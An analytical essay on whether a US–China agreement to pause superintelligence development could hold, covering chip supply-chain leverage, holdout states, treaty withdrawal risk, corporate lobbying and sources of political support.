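Even if the United States and China both joined, someone else could build superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that its agreement could work without universal membership because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them, the Dutch company ASML makes the essential lithography machines, and three Korean and American firms dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. If these companies' home countries joined, outsiders would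 have to rely on existing chips, which would wear out and become outdated.

To attract outsiders, the MIRI team proposes that members get supervised access to the coalition's compute for useful applications and that rich members help poor ones pay for monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and couldn't sell AI services to members. A country that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or destruction of its hardware.

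The team also acknowledges several weak points. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a small number of researchers who moved abroad could greatly help an outside project. A member could secretly move its own research to a country without inspectors. Companies in outside countries could undercut those that had to pay for safety measures, and the companies that lost business would press their governments not to join. The agreement would try to stop members' citizens from assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay for former AI developers to work on something safer.

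Better algorithms would let outsiders do more with fewer chips. The MIRI team thinks that a country with little compute would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. That is reassuring for a five-year pause but less so for one lasting several decades.

The team points to North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that stay out or cheat. North Korea isn't an encouraging example, because it built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. An outside superintelligence project would need more equipment from abroad than North Korea did. But the coalition would have to stop every such project, since one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

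Friedman thinks Plan A treats the countries in the supply chain too casually. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have their own demands, such as security guarantees or exemptions for their industries. If the coalition needed six such countries, and each had an independent 90 percent chance of joining, the chance of getting all six would be 53 percent. The actual chance is probably better, because these countries depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. But each would know that the others couldn't easily do without it, so it could ask for more.

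### Governments that change their minds

An agreement that passes the participation test for the leaders who sign it may fail it for their successors, as the Iran deal did after an American election. Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself sees a roughly 48 percent chance that Plan A's agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, which is equivalent to a little over 6 percent a year. At that rate, an agreement would have a 14 percent chance of lasting thirty years intact, which matters more for MIRI's long halt than for Plan A.

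American policy can also change without a new president. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, partly because of public anger at data centres and the technology industry's influence. Rhodium Group recounts that, within weeks, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over his ties to an executive at Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Treasury and the National Security Council then took over writing chip rules from the Commerce Department, which had been slow to act. What a Chinese negotiator had learned about American chip policy in October would have been out of date by December.

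Companies can weaken an agreement without persuading anyone to leave it. Rhodium Group summarises reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the officials responsible. It acted against Megaspeed only after the scandal broke. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026) recounts that in 2025 Trump first demanded 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China, then settled for 15 percent after negotiating with its chief executive. If an AI agreement left enforcement to officials whom companies could lobby in private, a rival might see the results as cheating by the government.

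A treaty approved by the Senate would have more standing than a president's promise, but approval wouldn't by itself prevent a sudden exit. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved, without asking Congress. Legislators could require their own approval for withdrawal, as Congress did for NATO in 2023. The MIRI team's agreement would instead make a departing state spend twelve months helping to neutralise its AI chips and data centres. A small country might have to comply, but if the United States or China refused, the other members would have to decide whether to use force against a nuclear power.

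### Who would defend an agreement?

American voters are a possible but uncertain source of support for an agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it was too slow. But people worry about AI for many reasons, including jobs and electricity bills, and a pause on frontier models might do little about either. Voters also have other concerns, while a company that stands to make billions from leaving an agreement can lobby against it every day. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes support for slowing AI in Washington and San Francisco as a fragile consensus that changes by the week.

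An agreement would be safer if it gave some companies a stake in keeping it, as the Montreal Protocol did for makers of new coolants. Firms that built monitoring devices or evaluated models would lose business if the agreement ended. Hospitals and manufacturers that relied on the coalition's supervised compute would also have a stake if leaving meant losing access. AI companies might value a pause too, because no rival could make their existing models obsolete, but this benefit would gradually shrink if competitors were allowed to catch up.

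Drafters would also have to avoid creating opponents. Under Plan A, companies would keep building data centres whose owners could earn more if governments loosened the limits. A freeze on new data centres would anger investors at first but leave fewer of them with unused capacity ten years later.

In China, public campaigns are unlikely to do much to make the government join an agreement or stay in it. According to an essay in Lawfare, censorship makes it hard for open opposition to AI to emerge, although people can discuss job losses and scams if they present them as problems of responsible governance. Supporters of an agreement would mostly have to be inside the state or close to it. A permanent joint inspectorate could help by giving Chinese ministries and their American counterparts staff, budgets and technical knowledge that depended on the agreement.
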